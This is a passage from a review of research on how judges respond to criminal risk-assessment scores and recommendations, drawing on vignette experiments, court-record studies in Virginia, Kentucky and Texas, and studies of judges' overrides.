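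The amount of detail made no difference to the risk estimates, though the researchers concede that the study may have been too small to detect one. People who ranked the formats clearly preferred the full list of factors and rated it easier to understand than the total alone, at about 3.7 out of 5 against 3.0. The choice between graph and table mattered only for the two burglaries, and in opposite directions.

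In this experiment, even people who saw only the total score also saw its rearrest rate. The results show that people who already know what a score means in percentages don't change their estimates much when they learn how the points add up. The experiment didn't test how the percentages themselves affect estimates, because no one saw a score without them.

The study also can't show whether the score affected sentences, because respondents chose a sentence only after seeing the score. All six offenders had actually gone to state prison, while 28 to 78 percent of respondents, depending on the case, would have sent them there. Ruback and colleagues take this as a sign that scores don't necessarily make punishment harsher. This is weak evidence, because the same respondents might have been just as lenient, or more so, without a score.

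### Judges and hypothetical facts

Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022), in *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, showed eight sitting pretrial judges from two states "counterfactual explanations" of the PSA. Each explanation gave the smallest change in the facts that would change the tool's recommendation. Because the PSA has only nine factors, the researchers could check every combination and keep those that differed from the defendant's record in a single factor.

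One such explanation for the invented defendant Daniel would be that Montana's grid would put him on Level 1 instead of Level 2 if he had no pending shoplifting charge. In theory, the judge can then see how much the recommendation depends on an unproven charge.

Eight judges thought aloud over video calls. They made a release decision using the PSA report, then saw an explanation of which hypothetical changes to the defendant's facts would change the recommendation, and could revise their decision. All eight mistook the hypothetical facts for real ones. They thought the defendant now had one fewer missed hearing, or a new pending charge, and some asked what the charge was. When the explanation listed some changes that would make the recommendation stricter and others that would relax it, several judges asked which were true. After the first four judges made this mistake, the researchers gave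 the other four a live lesson on what the explanations meant and how to use them. Nearly all of those four could explain the idea back, but all four still misread the explanations in the cases.

Once they understood the explanations, the judges ignored them and kept to their original decisions. "If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?" one asked. Yacoby and colleagues think this is because of legal training. Lawyers constantly ask whether an injury would have happened if the defendant had acted differently, but they don't ask what score a defendant with a different past would have received.

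The judge's question is also reasonable, because a judge who has decided on the facts of the case and given the PSA little weight doesn't need to know how easily its recommendation could change. One judge did see a use for this information, saying that a large jump caused by a single factor would raise doubts about the underlying maths. But the same judge said such a jump would also suggest that the original recommendation was "not restrictive enough". An explanation meant to show that a recommendation is fragile could therefore lead to stricter conditions.

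Eight judges are too few to measure an effect on decisions, but all eight made the same mistake, which is a serious warning about this format. Detaining someone in a real case because of a conviction that existed only in an explanation would probably violate that person's right to due process. A plain list of the defendant's actual factors looks safer, and several of the judges said they already paid more attention to that list than to the scores.

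### Labels, percentages and warnings

Wording can change how risky the same person seems. Ruback and colleagues cite earlier research in which people saw more risk in "1 in 10" than in "10 percent", and another study in which people were more willing to commit someone described as 26 percent likely to be violent than someone described as 74 percent likely not to be. Montana's release grid uses the reassuring wording, showing that 57 percent of people with Daniel's arrest score had no new arrest. A judge who read instead that 43 percent were arrested again might well be stricter.

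The studies that directly compared labels with numbers tested jurors. Palo Alto University's *Juror Ratings of Risk Appear Dependent Upon Communication Format in Static-99R Reports* summarises one such study of the Static-99R, a risk tool for men convicted of sexual offences. Jurors rated risk differently depending on how it was presented, and they seemed more receptive to categories than to statistical explanations. A risk ratio gives how many times as likely a person is to reoffend as a comparison group. Jurors ignored or misunderstood these ratios, especially when they indicated low risk.

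A percentage printed beside a label may have little effect, but that isn't a reason to leave it out, because people can readily accept a label while having quite different ideas of what it means. *Communicating violence risk during testimony* (Batastini, Vitacco and colleagues, 2019) found that adding visual aids and examples of base rates to an expert's numerical evidence did not affect how mock jurors saw the risk or what they decided on sentencing or release. They mostly went along with the expert.

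In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed COMPAS scores at sentencing only with written warnings about the tool's limits. *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations* (Engel and Grgić-Hlača, 2021) tested those warnings on 878 members of the public who had served on juries, using 50 past cases with known outcomes. According to Max Planck Law, the warnings changed participants' estimates of reoffending and their confidence, but not their decisions about bail. Participants got no better at identifying the defendants who went on to reoffend. Neither rewriting the warnings in plain language nor adding that the predictions were not very accurate made any essential difference.

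The participants made bail decisions, although the court wrote its warnings for sentencing, and judges might take a supreme court's instructions more seriously than the public does. Still, this is the most direct comparison of scores with and without context, and the added information did not change participants' decisions.

Percentages may also fail to affect decisions because people don't apply the 50% cutoff a statistician would expect. In *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021) asked members of the public for both a percentage and a yes-or-no prediction of rearrest. People often predicted "yes" when their own percentage was well below 50. After seeing a tool's percentage, they moved their own substantially towards it but rarely changed their yes-or-no prediction.

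In *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, by Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi, participants saw the tool's answer as a yes or no. They changed their predictions in 7 percent of cases, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi. Fogliato and colleagues note that many of these changes were to match the tool, and suspect that the form of the advice explains why their own results differed. A tool that gives a category may therefore influence a yes-or-no choice more than one that gives a percentage, but this compares two separate experiments that differed in other ways.

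### Race and first impressions in online studies

Online studies with members of the public are cheap enough to test many more decisions, but they are weaker evidence about courts. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, recruited 554 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each participant judged 25 real defendants, estimating the chance that each would miss court or be arrested if released before trial, and earned more money for accurate answers. One group also saw a tool's prediction for each defendant.

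The researchers measured the tool's influence by comparing the estimates of people who saw its predictions with those of people who did not. If people without the tool put a defendant's risk at 30 percent, the tool predicts 50 percent, and people who see that prediction estimate 40 percent, the influence is 0.5, because they moved halfway to the tool's figure. When the tool predicted a higher risk than people estimated without it, its influence was 25.9 percent stronger for Black defendants than for white ones. Participants were also 36.4 percent more likely to estimate a higher risk than the tool did when the defendant was Black. People with the tool were more accurate than those without it, but less accurate than the tool alone, and they could not tell how good its predictions were.

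Fogliato and colleagues looked for the same racial pattern, using records of people sentenced in Pennsylvania, and did not find it. Their tool used race as a factor and Green and Chen's did not, which may have affected the results. Because the two results conflict and neither study included judges, it remains uncertain whether people apply scores unevenly by race when reading written cases.

Fogliato and colleagues also tested for anchoring, the tendency of a first number to pull later judgments towards it, and found no sign of it. If risk scores did anchor judges, an obvious precaution would be to have judges make their own estimate before seeing the score. In the experiment, some participants saw the tool's prediction together with the case, and others had to give their own answer first. Those who answered first ended up closer to the tool's prediction, perhaps because being asked for a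 second answer suggests that the first needs changing. The before-and-after estimates in the Pennsylvania county study may exaggerate the score's effect for the same reason, though that effect was small anyway.

An earlier experiment by Green and Chen found that people predicted better when they committed to an answer before seeing the score, so the evidence on this precaution is also mixed. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list several experiments in which professional judges showed anchoring, but none of the studies described here tested whether a risk score anchors judges. The participants who showed no anchoring spent a median of ten seconds on each case, and a judge who reads a file for several minutes might behave differently.

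### Youth behind the words "high risk"

A bare label also hides why a person scored high, which matters most when the reason is age. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth*, Stevenson and Slobogin (2018) examined COMPAS's violence score, whose formula is secret. They measured how much of the variation in scores each known fact explained among 4,020 people whom Broward County had scored before trial.

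| Facts used to reproduce the violence score | Share of variation explained |
| --- | --- |
| Age alone | 57% |
| Current charge, juvenile record, prior arrests and prior incarceration | About 20% |
| Gender and race | 10% |
| Age and number of prior arrests | 68% |
| All seven facts | 72% |

Age explained 57 percent of the variation in COMPAS's violence score among people in Broward, but that doesn't mean it supplies 57 percent of any one defendant's score. Some of the effect may come through facts the two researchers didn't have, such as unemployment, which is more common among the young. Age mattered far more to the violence score than anything else they could measure, though it explained only 27 percent of the variation in the general score.

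Their argument starts from two ways youth can affect a sentence. Young people are more likely to commit new crimes, which can count in favour of locking them up. They are also less to blame, as the Supreme Court has held in cases about juveniles facing death or life without parole, and many states treat young adults more leniently too. A judge may legitimately weigh one consideration against the other, but no theory of punishment treats youth as a reason for more blame.

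Stevenson and Slobogin fear that a label can have that result without the judge noticing. "High risk of violence" sounds like a judgment of character, and courts often connect dangerousness with bad character. They imagine two defendants. James is 18 and charged with marijuana possession, has another charge pending and has missed court once. Carl is 40 and charged with aggravated assault, and has convictions for armed robbery and selling cocaine. The two could easily get the same violence score. Carl's would come mostly from what he has done and James's mostly from his age, but a judge who sees only the label may think badly of them both.

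Publishing a tool's formula doesn't help if judges never look at it. In Virginia's tool for fraud and larceny, being 18 instead of 50 adds 21 points, while three or more adult felony convictions add 15. The weights are public, but only 29 percent of judges in the state's survey called themselves very familiar with the tool. If judges had followed it completely, the largest change would have been a rise in the incarceration of defendants under 23 relative to older defendants, according to a working paper by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac.

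Stevenson and Slobogin propose printing the three most influential factors beside each score. James's report would list his age, the pending charge and the missed hearing, and Carl's would list the violent charge, the earlier violent convictions and his time in prison. This needs no new tool, and even a company with a secret formula could do it without revealing the weights.

Age predicts crime well, so James may be as likely as Carl to commit a violent offence, and a judge who discounts his score because of his youth may underestimate that risk. But violence declines steeply with age, so a risk that comes mostly from being 18 should fall within a few years. This weakens the case for a long sentence to prevent crime.

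Stevenson and Slobogin did not test their argument on judges. The drug-case experiment gives it some indirect support, because poverty, like youth, can count for or against a defendant, and risk information appeared to turn it from a mitigating fact into an aggravating one. One of the eight judges who saw the PSA explanations objected to a new-arrest score of 2 for a defendant aged 20 or younger with no criminal history, since he had "only got the one charge". The judge took the score for a record of past conduct, when it probably reflected the defendant's age. This misunderstanding led the judge to distrust the score, whereas Stevenson and Slobogin worry about judges who trust it too much. A line naming age as the main factor would have helped in both situations.

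### Comparisons with and without judges

The table groups the comparisons in these experiments by who took part. Researchers have also used records of real bail decisions to study how judges respond to recommendations.

| Comparison | Judges | Other participants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk information or none | 340 on an adult drug case, 139 on a juvenile theft | 554 people online, on pretrial release |
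| Total score or total with its factors, both with rearrest rates | 24, not analysed separately | 176 lawyers, probation officers and others |
| Before and after a counterfactual explanation | 8, on pretrial release | None |
| Label or number | None | Jurors, on sexual offending |
| Score with or without warnings | None | 878 former jurors, on bail |
| Score before or after one's own estimate | None | People online, on rearrest |
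| Label with or without its main reasons | None | None |

The experiment with by far the most judges tested whether to provide risk information at all. Experiments on how to present it have mainly used jurors, lawyers, probation officers and people online. Unlike these groups, judges have sentenced many people and formed their own expectations, which might make them less responsive to an explanation than a juror would be, or better able to use one.

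### What a written case leaves out

When participants know that a case is invented or long closed, they know their decisions can't put anyone in jail or lead to the newspaper stories that worry real judges. A score that lowers their risk estimates may therefore not lower sentences in court.

Written cases are also much simpler than real ones. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that participants in laboratory studies usually receive only facts relevant to the prediction, in the same form each time. A judge also has police reports, victims' statements and the defendant's manner in the courtroom to consider. In court, a score might help more, by directing attention to the most predictive facts, or it might be lost among everything else. These studies also have no prosecutor or defence attorney arguing about the score, so the results can't show what happens when one side quotes it and the other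 attacks it.

Judges also consider more than risk when they choose a sentence. Fogliato and colleagues analysed real sentencing decisions in Pennsylvania and found that incarceration depended on the seriousness of the crime as well as the chance of rearrest. A judge might accept a new estimate of someone's risk and still give the same sentence for a serious burglary, because the judge thinks the crime deserves it.

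The participants may also be unrepresentative. About one in five recipients completed the Pennsylvania survey, and the response rate for the juvenile study was 9.2 percent. Judges in the juvenile study could also recommend an intensive programme for Steve just by choosing it from a list. Where treatment places are scarce, as in much of Virginia, a score that persuaded a judge to choose a programme might not change the sentence.

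## What court records show after a tool is introduced

Court records, unlike written cases, show what judges did with real defendants, and they cover tens of thousands of decisions. But researchers didn't choose who got a score. A court usually introduces a tool for everyone at once, often during a larger reform, so researchers have to estimate what judges would have done without the tool.

### Finding a comparison

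The simplest way to estimate a tool's effect is to compare decisions before and after a court adopts it. This comparison is misleading if something else changed at the same time, such as the law or the mix of crimes reaching the court. Researchers therefore often follow a second group of cases that the tool doesn't cover, a method economists call difference-in-differences. Suppose incarceration falls by 5 percentage points among drug offenders, who get scores, and by 3 points among burglars, who don't. The estimated effect of the tool is then a reduction of 2 points.

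Researchers can also compare people whose scores fall just on either side of a cut-off. In Virginia, one point can determine whether a person's paperwork recommends an alternative to prison, and people on either side of the cut-off are alike in most other ways. If judges jail those without the recommendation more often, the recommendation is the likely reason. The result applies only to people with scores near the cut-off.

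A third approach compares judges in the many courts where a clerk assigns cases more or less at random. Each judge sees a similar mix of defendants over a year, so any large difference in results comes from the judges themselves.

### The outcome nobody sees

Court records show what people did after release, but not what jailed people would have done if released. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this the selective label problem (the "label" is the recorded outcome). It makes it harder to judge whether a decision was right.

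People whom a judge jails may be more likely to reoffend than people with the same score whom the judge releases, so the released group's rearrest rate may not apply to the jailed group. In an invented example, 100 men have the same score. The judge jails 40 of them because of things that the tool doesn't record, such as a threat to a witness, and releases the other 60. Police rearrest 12 of those 60, or 20 percent. If the same rate applied to the 40 jailed men, 8 of them would have been rearrested after release and 32 would not. But the threats may have been a sign of higher risk. If 20 of the 40 would have been rearrested, the judge predicted rearrest much better than the 20 percent rate implies.

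A judge's decision is also a poor guide to the risk the judge predicted, because judges weigh blame as well as risk. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this the omitted payoff problem. It is worse at sentencing than at bail, where the law usually limits judges to considering the risks of flight and new crime.

Some researchers get around the missing outcome by counting new crimes among everyone the court dealt with, jailed or not, and checking whether the total changed when the tool was introduced. People in jail mostly count as not having reoffended, which the researchers intend, because preventing crime is part of the purpose of incarceration. This method measures a policy's effect on public safety, but not how well any particular judge predicted reoffending.

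### What happened to sentences in Virginia

Court records on Virginia's nonviolent risk tool, the NVRA, have been studied more than those on any other sentencing tool in the literature covered here. Garrett and Monahan, who also surveyed the state's judges, examined how judges used the tool in 2016. It scored 46 percent of the people who qualified for it as low risk and so recommended them for an alternative to prison. Of those recommended, 42 percent received an alternative, or about 19 percent of everyone who qualified. Judges and judicial circuits varied greatly in how often they followed the recommendation.

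The 42 percent figure doesn't measure the tool's influence. Some of those people would have got probation without it, and some of the rest may have got a shorter jail term because of it.

To measure a tool's influence, researchers have to look at what changed when it was introduced. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges changed their sentences in response to the tool, but with no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration. Most of the detail is in their 2019 working paper and in the *Online Appendix* (2023) to the published article.

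Virginia introduced the tool statewide on July 1, 2002, the start of its 2003 fiscal year. A probation officer or prosecutor filled in the worksheets and, if the offender scored below the cut-off, ticked a box labelled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment" on the cover page, right under the guideline sentence. Judges had to look through the worksheets to find the score itself, and the worksheets gave no reoffending rate or other context for interpreting it.

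The ticked box affected sentencing. Offenders who scored just below the cut-off were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated than those just above it, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. Across the state, sentence length also followed predicted risk about a quarter more closely than before.

Stevenson and Doleac found that the tool barely changed incarceration and did not detectably improve public safety. They studied 64,675 felony sentences from fiscal years 2001 to 2004, comparing offenders who qualified for the tool with those who didn't. Incarceration rose by 1 percentage point in the qualifying group relative to the others, and new felony convictions within three years of sentencing rose by 0.8 points. Both changes were small enough to be chance. When the researchers counted the three years from release instead, reconvictions rose by 1.6 points, which is harder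 to attribute to chance, but the rise was half as large and no longer statistically significant when they counted new charges.

Judges sentenced offenders below the risk-score cutoff more leniently and those above it more harshly, and the two changes cancelled out.

### Why moving prison time didn't cut crime

If prison time shifted towards riskier people, crime should have fallen a little. Stevenson and Doleac tested several explanations for why it didn't.

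One possible explanation was that prison makes people more likely to reoffend, so locking up more high-risk offenders undid the benefit. The researchers found no sign of this. Among offenders near the cut-off, incarceration reduced reconvictions for up to seven years, including the time they spent in prison.

The tool also predicts badly. Its AUC was 0.579, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. To see whether a better tool was possible, the researchers built their own with a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees. They gave it exact age, a much fuller criminal record and race, but its AUC was only 0.591. This suggests that Virginia's records can't support much better predictions. The tool covers only people convicted of drug offences, larceny or fraud who have no violent convictions, and it is hard to rank people who are so alike.

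The study's main explanation is that judges had other aims. Offenders under 23 got sentences nearly a quarter shorter than older offenders who had the same score and guideline sentence and appeared before the same judge. Youth raises the score, so this leniency worked against the tool. According to the working paper, adopting the tool raised young offenders' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older offenders, and would have raised it by 15 if judges had always followed the recommendations. Similarly, in the published article's simulations, following the tool strictly would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for the young.

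Judges also gave Black offenders sentences about 12 percent longer than those of others with the same score. The comparison controls for the judge, the guideline sentence and the researchers' own, more detailed risk prediction, which included race, so differences in risk that could be predicted from the state's records don't explain the gap. Judges may have known things the records lacked, but to explain the gap, that information would have to be consistently less favourable to Black defendants.

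The working paper reports no statewide change in the racial gap after the tool was introduced. But the gap grew in the courts where the tool had the most influence, partly because Black offenders had higher scores and partly because judges there were more lenient when a high-scoring offender was white.

The tool's influence on judges also faded over time, and Stevenson and Doleac infer that judges didn't find it useful. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai take the Virginia results as evidence that a single predicted outcome can't represent everything a sentence is meant to achieve. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find the decline more reassuring, because lawyers have often worried that judges would come to rely on such tools without thinking.

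Only about 70 percent of the offenders who seemed to qualify were scored, which dilutes any effect of the tool. Most sentences in Virginia also come from guilty pleas. Juries decide about 2 percent of felony convictions, and judges sitting without a jury decide another 10 percent. Prosecutors have the score while they negotiate pleas, so a sentence that looks in the data like a judge overriding the tool may come from a deal that the judge only approved.

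In 2013 the state revised the tool and dropped social factors such as employment and marital status. Critics had good reasons to object to those factors, but Stevenson and Doleac found no sign that the revision changed sentences, racial gaps or reoffending.

### A more hopeful account of the same tool

Yi-Jen Ho, a management scientist at Tulane University, and colleagues reached a much more favourable view after examining more than 50,000 drug, fraud and larceny convictions in Virginia. Tulane's January 2024 news release, *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders*, gives the results, though the tool it calls "AI software" is a table of points. A recommendation raised a low-risk offender's likelihood of avoiding incarceration by 16 percent for drug crimes, 11 percent for fraud and 6 percent for larceny, and shortened jail terms by nearly a month on average. Ho concluded that following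 the recommendations reduces both incarceration and reoffending.

| Study | Cases | What the researchers compared | Result for incarceration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Garrett and Monahan | Offenders who qualified for the tool in 2016 | Recommendations and actual sentences | 42% of low-risk offenders got an alternative |
| Stevenson and Doleac | Felony sentences around the tool's arrival in 2002 | Scores on either side of the cut-off | 6 points lower just below it |
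| Stevenson and Doleac | The same period | Qualifying and other offenders, before and after | No detectable change |
| Ho and colleagues | Over 50,000 convictions with the tool in use | Offenders with and without a recommendation | 6% to 16% better chance of avoiding it |

These results conflict much less than the conclusions drawn from them. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 offenders, half score below the cut-off. Before the tool, judges jail 60 percent of each half, or 600 people. Afterwards they jail 54 percent of the lower half (270 people) and 66 percent of the upper half (330), which is still 600. A researcher who compares the two halves after the change correctly finds that people with a recommendation are 12 percentage points less likely to go to jail, and one who compares totals before and after correctly finds no difference. Ho's sample appears to come entirely from courts that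 were already using the tool, so it can show that the recommendation helped those who got it, but not that Virginia jailed fewer people.

The claim about reoffending is weaker. According to Tulane University, about 14 percent of offenders reoffended when judges followed a recommendation for an alternative to incarceration, compared with 25.71 percent when judges incarcerated them anyway. We can't conclude from these rates that jail caused the difference, because the low-scoring people whom judges jailed may already have been riskier. A judge may have noticed a relapse into drug use or a string of broken promises, for example. To avoid this problem, Stevenson and Doleac compared people just above and below the cut-off, and found that incarceration lowered reconvictions. However, they counted reconvictions from sentencing, so the period included time behind bars. Jail could still make people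 more likely to offend after release, but the gap between 14 and 26 percent isn't good evidence that it does.

The two studies agree on race. Ho found that judges were more likely to refuse a recommended alternative when the offender was Black. Black offenders received 6 percent fewer alternatives than similar white offenders, and their jail terms were a month longer on average. Judges usually treat women more leniently than men, and the recommendations did narrow that gap. Ho suggests that judges pause and reconsider whenever they depart from the advice.

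### Kentucky adds a recommendation to an old score

Virginia's judges began receiving the score and the recommendation at the same time, so nobody can tell which of them influenced the judges' decisions. Kentucky's bail courts offer a rare chance to separate the two. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) examines a Kentucky law that, from June 2011, recommended that judges set no money bail for defendants with low or moderate risk scores. Judges were already receiving risk predictions before then, and the predictions did not change. High-risk defendants got no recommendation.

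After the recommendations were introduced, lenient decisions for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by 10 to 15 percentage points, or about 50 percent, relative to the trend for high-risk defendants. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, reasoned that if recommendations mattered only as information about risk, they should have changed nothing, because the judges already had that information.

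Comparing defendants just below and just above the line between moderate and high risk would mislead, because other things besides the recommendation change there, presumably including the label the judge sees. So Albright measured the jump in leniency at the line before the law and subtracted it from the jump afterwards. If, to use invented numbers, judges were lenient 5 percentage points more often just below the line before the law and 17 points more often after it, the recommendation would account for 12 points. The effect Albright found in these marginal cases was again about 50 percent.

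Albright's explanation is that a recommendation changes how much blame a judge faces for a mistake. When a released defendant commits a violent crime, a judge who ignored a recommendation to detain looks reckless, while a judge who followed a recommendation to release can point to the legislature. This fits what judges have told interviewers about their fear of headlines.

Stevenson and Doleac suspected something similar with Virginia's tool for sex offenders, which can only make the guidelines harsher, by raising the top of the recommended range by 50, 100 or 300 percent. Offenders just above one of its cut-offs got sentences about a third longer than those just below it. But after the tool was introduced in 2001, incarceration rates and sentence lengths fell for sex offenders as a whole. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score may have protected judges from blame if an offender who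 got a lenient sentence reoffended. They acknowledge that this is a guess, but the fall is odd for a tool that can only add punishment, and better information is a poor explanation because the worksheet contained no reoffending rates.

Albright assumes in the test that Kentucky judges already understood the predictions. If many didn't, some of the effect may have come from better understanding rather than cover. A judge who didn't know how much risk "moderate" stood for would have learned from a recommendation to release "moderate" defendants that the legislature thought the risk acceptable, which is a crude form of score context. Printing the actual failure rates without a recommendation would help to separate the two explanations, but Kentucky didn't do that.

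Who issued the recommendation may matter too. Kentucky's came from an act of the legislature, and a release grid drawn up by court staff might give a judge less protection.

The effect was large only relative to a low starting point. An increase of 10 to 15 percentage points was a 50 percent rise because judges had previously been lenient in only about a quarter of these cases.

Black defendants benefited less from a lenient recommendation than white defendants with the same scores, mainly because judges in places with larger Black populations responded to it less. Albright suggests that a recommendation protects judges less from political blame in more racially mixed places. A rule written to apply equally to everyone can widen a racial gap if the judges who follow it are mostly in whiter counties. Before the law, rural defendants in Kentucky were already about 8 percentage points more likely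 to be detained before trial than defendants in cities and suburbs, according to an earlier study by Stevenson that Cofone and Khern-am-nuai quote.

### Two months in Travis County

Travis County, Texas, began using its pretrial tool on January 14, 2013. No defendant had a research-based risk score the day before, and about three-quarters had one from that date on. The county had not advertised the date, so people booked into jail in the days before and after it should have been similar, and the researchers checked that they were.

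The tool was the Ohio system's pretrial version, which scores defendants on age, missed hearings, earlier jail terms, employment, housing and drug abuse. A pretrial officer interviewed the defendant, added up the points and often made a recommendation. If the officer recommended release, the recommendation went to the judge.

Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025), in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, found that release without money bail rose by 6.5 percent and pretrial detention fell by 8.5 percent after a risk assessment tool was introduced, but neither effect lasted more than two months. Violent crime before trial did not increase, and there was weak evidence that nonviolent crime rose.

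The fading of the effect matters more than its size, because a county that had evaluated its tool in March 2013 would have concluded that it worked. An overnight switch is ideal for measuring what happens in the first weeks, but that is also when judges are most likely to pay attention to a new form. The same researchers' 2018 working paper had reported similar gains, mostly among poor defendants, and suggested that such policies could save counties money and narrow the gap between rich and poor.

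Bail records were missing for about 11 percent of defendants. The county attributed this to clerical oversights unrelated to the new policy. If the county was wrong, the 6.5 percent effect could be off by a good deal, since it is no larger than the share of missing records.

The effect of introducing a tool faded over years in Virginia and over weeks in Travis County, though the tools and the kinds of court were different. Neither study shows why. Judges may have lost interest, found that the scores rarely gave them new information, or returned to old habits after the first uncomfortable case.

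Less rigorous studies have tended to find more favourable results. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a review of 22 observational studies by Viljoen and colleagues, which found lower incarceration (an odds ratio of 0.63) and lower reoffending (0.85) where courts used risk tools. If half of all defendants had gone to jail without a tool, an odds ratio of 0.63 would reduce that to about 39 percent, a far bigger change than any in Virginia or Travis County. But Viljoen and colleagues rated more than half of the studies as having a serious risk of bias and called the evidence weak. Agencies often adopt a tool along with new money or new treatment programmes, and a simple comparison attributes the combined effect to the tool.

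### Which judges override well

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines whether judges are right to set the advice aside as often as they do. It studies bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city that was one of the first in the country to adopt a pretrial tool. The analysis had to account for not knowing what the people those judges detained would have done if released.

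The method depends on cases reaching judges more or less at random. In an invented example, three judges see similar defendants with low scores. One releases 60 percent of them, and 10 percent of those released miss court or get arrested. Another releases 80 percent, and 13 percent fail. The third releases 90 percent, and 14.5 percent fail. The failure rate rises by 1.5 points for every 10-point increase in the release rate. If that trend continued, about 16 percent would fail under a judge who released everyone. The trend across judges therefore gives an estimate for defendants who were detained, even though no judge released everyone.

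With such estimates, the researchers could compare each judge with the tool at the same release rate. This is fairer than comparing raw failure rates, because a stricter judge will have fewer failures just by releasing fewer people. If a judge releases 70 percent of defendants and 18 percent of them fail, but releasing the 70 percent with the lowest scores would have led to a failure rate of 15 percent, the judge's overrides raised the failure rate by three percentage points.

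On average, judges' overrides of the tool raised the rate of missed hearings and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent. Nine judges in ten did worse than the tool when they overrode it, and nearly 70 percent of judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. The remaining tenth beat the tool, but the sample had only 62 judges, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, so that tenth is about six people.

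The better and worse judges had similar years of experience, politics and overall release rates. They also overrode the tool about equally often, and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. The better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement, but the biggest difference was in how they used case context, the facts that the tool leaves out.

The weaker judges detained people for having an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of whether they will come to court, and gave too little weight to aggravating circumstances, which are a better one. They relied more on money bail, while the better judges more often ordered drug treatment or counselling. After a hearing about a defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, the weaker judges started detaining more low-risk people, although that arrest was irrelevant to the new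 defendants' risk. In a survey, the weaker judges also rated demographic factors such as race as far more important than the better judges did. The better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford to pay.

The common complaint that a score ignores the individual is partly right. Some facts outside the score improve decisions, and a few judges use them well. But most judges in this city had the same facts and made worse decisions with them than they would have made without them.

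### How much judges disagree without a score

Judges who ignore a score use their own rules, which vary. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in the more serious misdemeanour cases in Harris County, Texas. They looked for a short set of yes-or-no questions, about things like age, earlier warrants and pending cases, that would reproduce each magistrate's decisions. The analysis did not include a risk score.

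For 17 of the 21 magistrates, such a rule matched at least 85 percent of decisions after the researchers excluded cases that no good rule could explain. But each magistrate had a different rule. A magistrate made the same decision in similar cases 76 percent of the time, while two magistrates agreed about 55 percent of the time. One pair disagreed in 94 percent of the identified cases involving people aged 24 or younger.

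The unexplained decisions, between 2 and 33 percent of each magistrate's cases, look most like individual judgment. The researchers read the hearing records for a sample of them and traced every one to an error in the data, a charge in another county that the database didn't include, or a detail that the magistrate mentioned and the database had no field for. A tool using the same database would have been wrong in the same cases. This is the best argument for continuing to let judges override the tool, but it is narrower than the one judges usually make, because it applies to a minority of cases and mostly involves facts that a clerk or defence attorney could point out.

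*What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024) found similar variation among judges who did have a tool. When it recommended release, 15 percent of judges followed it less than 40 percent of the time and 22 percent followed it more than 70 percent of the time. Judges who departed from the recommendation often did so because they gave criminal history and the seriousness of the charge more weight than the tool already had. The researchers could not explain half of the variation by anything they knew about the judges, such as their age, district or former job.

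The judges who followed the tool most released over three times as many defendants as those who followed it least, yet the defendants assigned to the two groups reoffended at the same rate. Racial gaps in detention were smaller among the judges who followed it more. Anwar and colleagues conclude that if the other judges followed the tool as closely, courts could release more people without making the public less safe.

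That may be right, but a judge who releases nearly everyone will agree with nearly every recommendation to release, even without reading it. The comparison therefore shows that lenient judges in this system do no measurable harm, but it is less clear that the tool made them lenient. The result on race and Albright's can both be true, though they seem to conflict. Racial gaps may shrink when a given judge follows the tool more closely, and still grow across a state if the judges who do so mostly see white defendants.

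### Mistakes or different aims

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise a 2018 simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues that used New York City bail records to estimate what would happen if a machine-learning model made the decisions. The model could have cut crime by up to 24.7 percent with no more people in jail, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 percent with no more crime. Judges released defendants with a 75 percent predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48 percent risk, and they gave too much weight to the current charge.

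No court that has introduced a tool has had results like those in the simulation, partly because the simulation took the judge out of the decision. Stevenson and Doleac add that the simulation may have counted deliberate leniency as error. If judges release 19-year-olds because they think jail is bad for teenagers, counting every rearrest as a judge's mistake will overstate how much a model can improve on their decisions. Stevenson and Doleac expect this problem to apply at bail as well as at sentencing.

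Angelova and colleagues have some evidence against that for bail. Judges in the city they studied may lawfully consider only the risk of misconduct, and the overrides performed about as badly when defendants were grouped by age, race or education. Rambachan, who reanalysed the New York records with fewer assumptions about what judges want, estimated more cautiously that at least 20 percent of judges make systematic prediction errors. The gap between that figure and Angelova's 90 percent partly reflects different cities and methods, and partly how much the results depend on assuming that judges have only one aim.

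Sentences can't be judged only as predictions of reoffending, because the law also tells judges to consider blame. When Virginia's judges gave a 20-year-old a shorter sentence than the score suggested, they may have been treating youth as a reason for less blame, so the shorter sentence can't be counted as a bad prediction. Blame can't justify the longer sentences they gave Black offenders than white offenders with the same scores, because race has no bearing on blame.

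## Randomised trials in working courts

In two US pretrial systems, researchers randomly chose which defendants' files would include a risk score for the judge. Such a trial combines the strengths of written-case experiments and court records, because the decisions are real and the groups differ only by chance. A new law or a change in local crime would affect both groups, since judges decide both kinds of case in the same weeks. Both trials tested the PSA at the first decision after an arrest, not at sentencing.

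### Odd and even cases in Dane County

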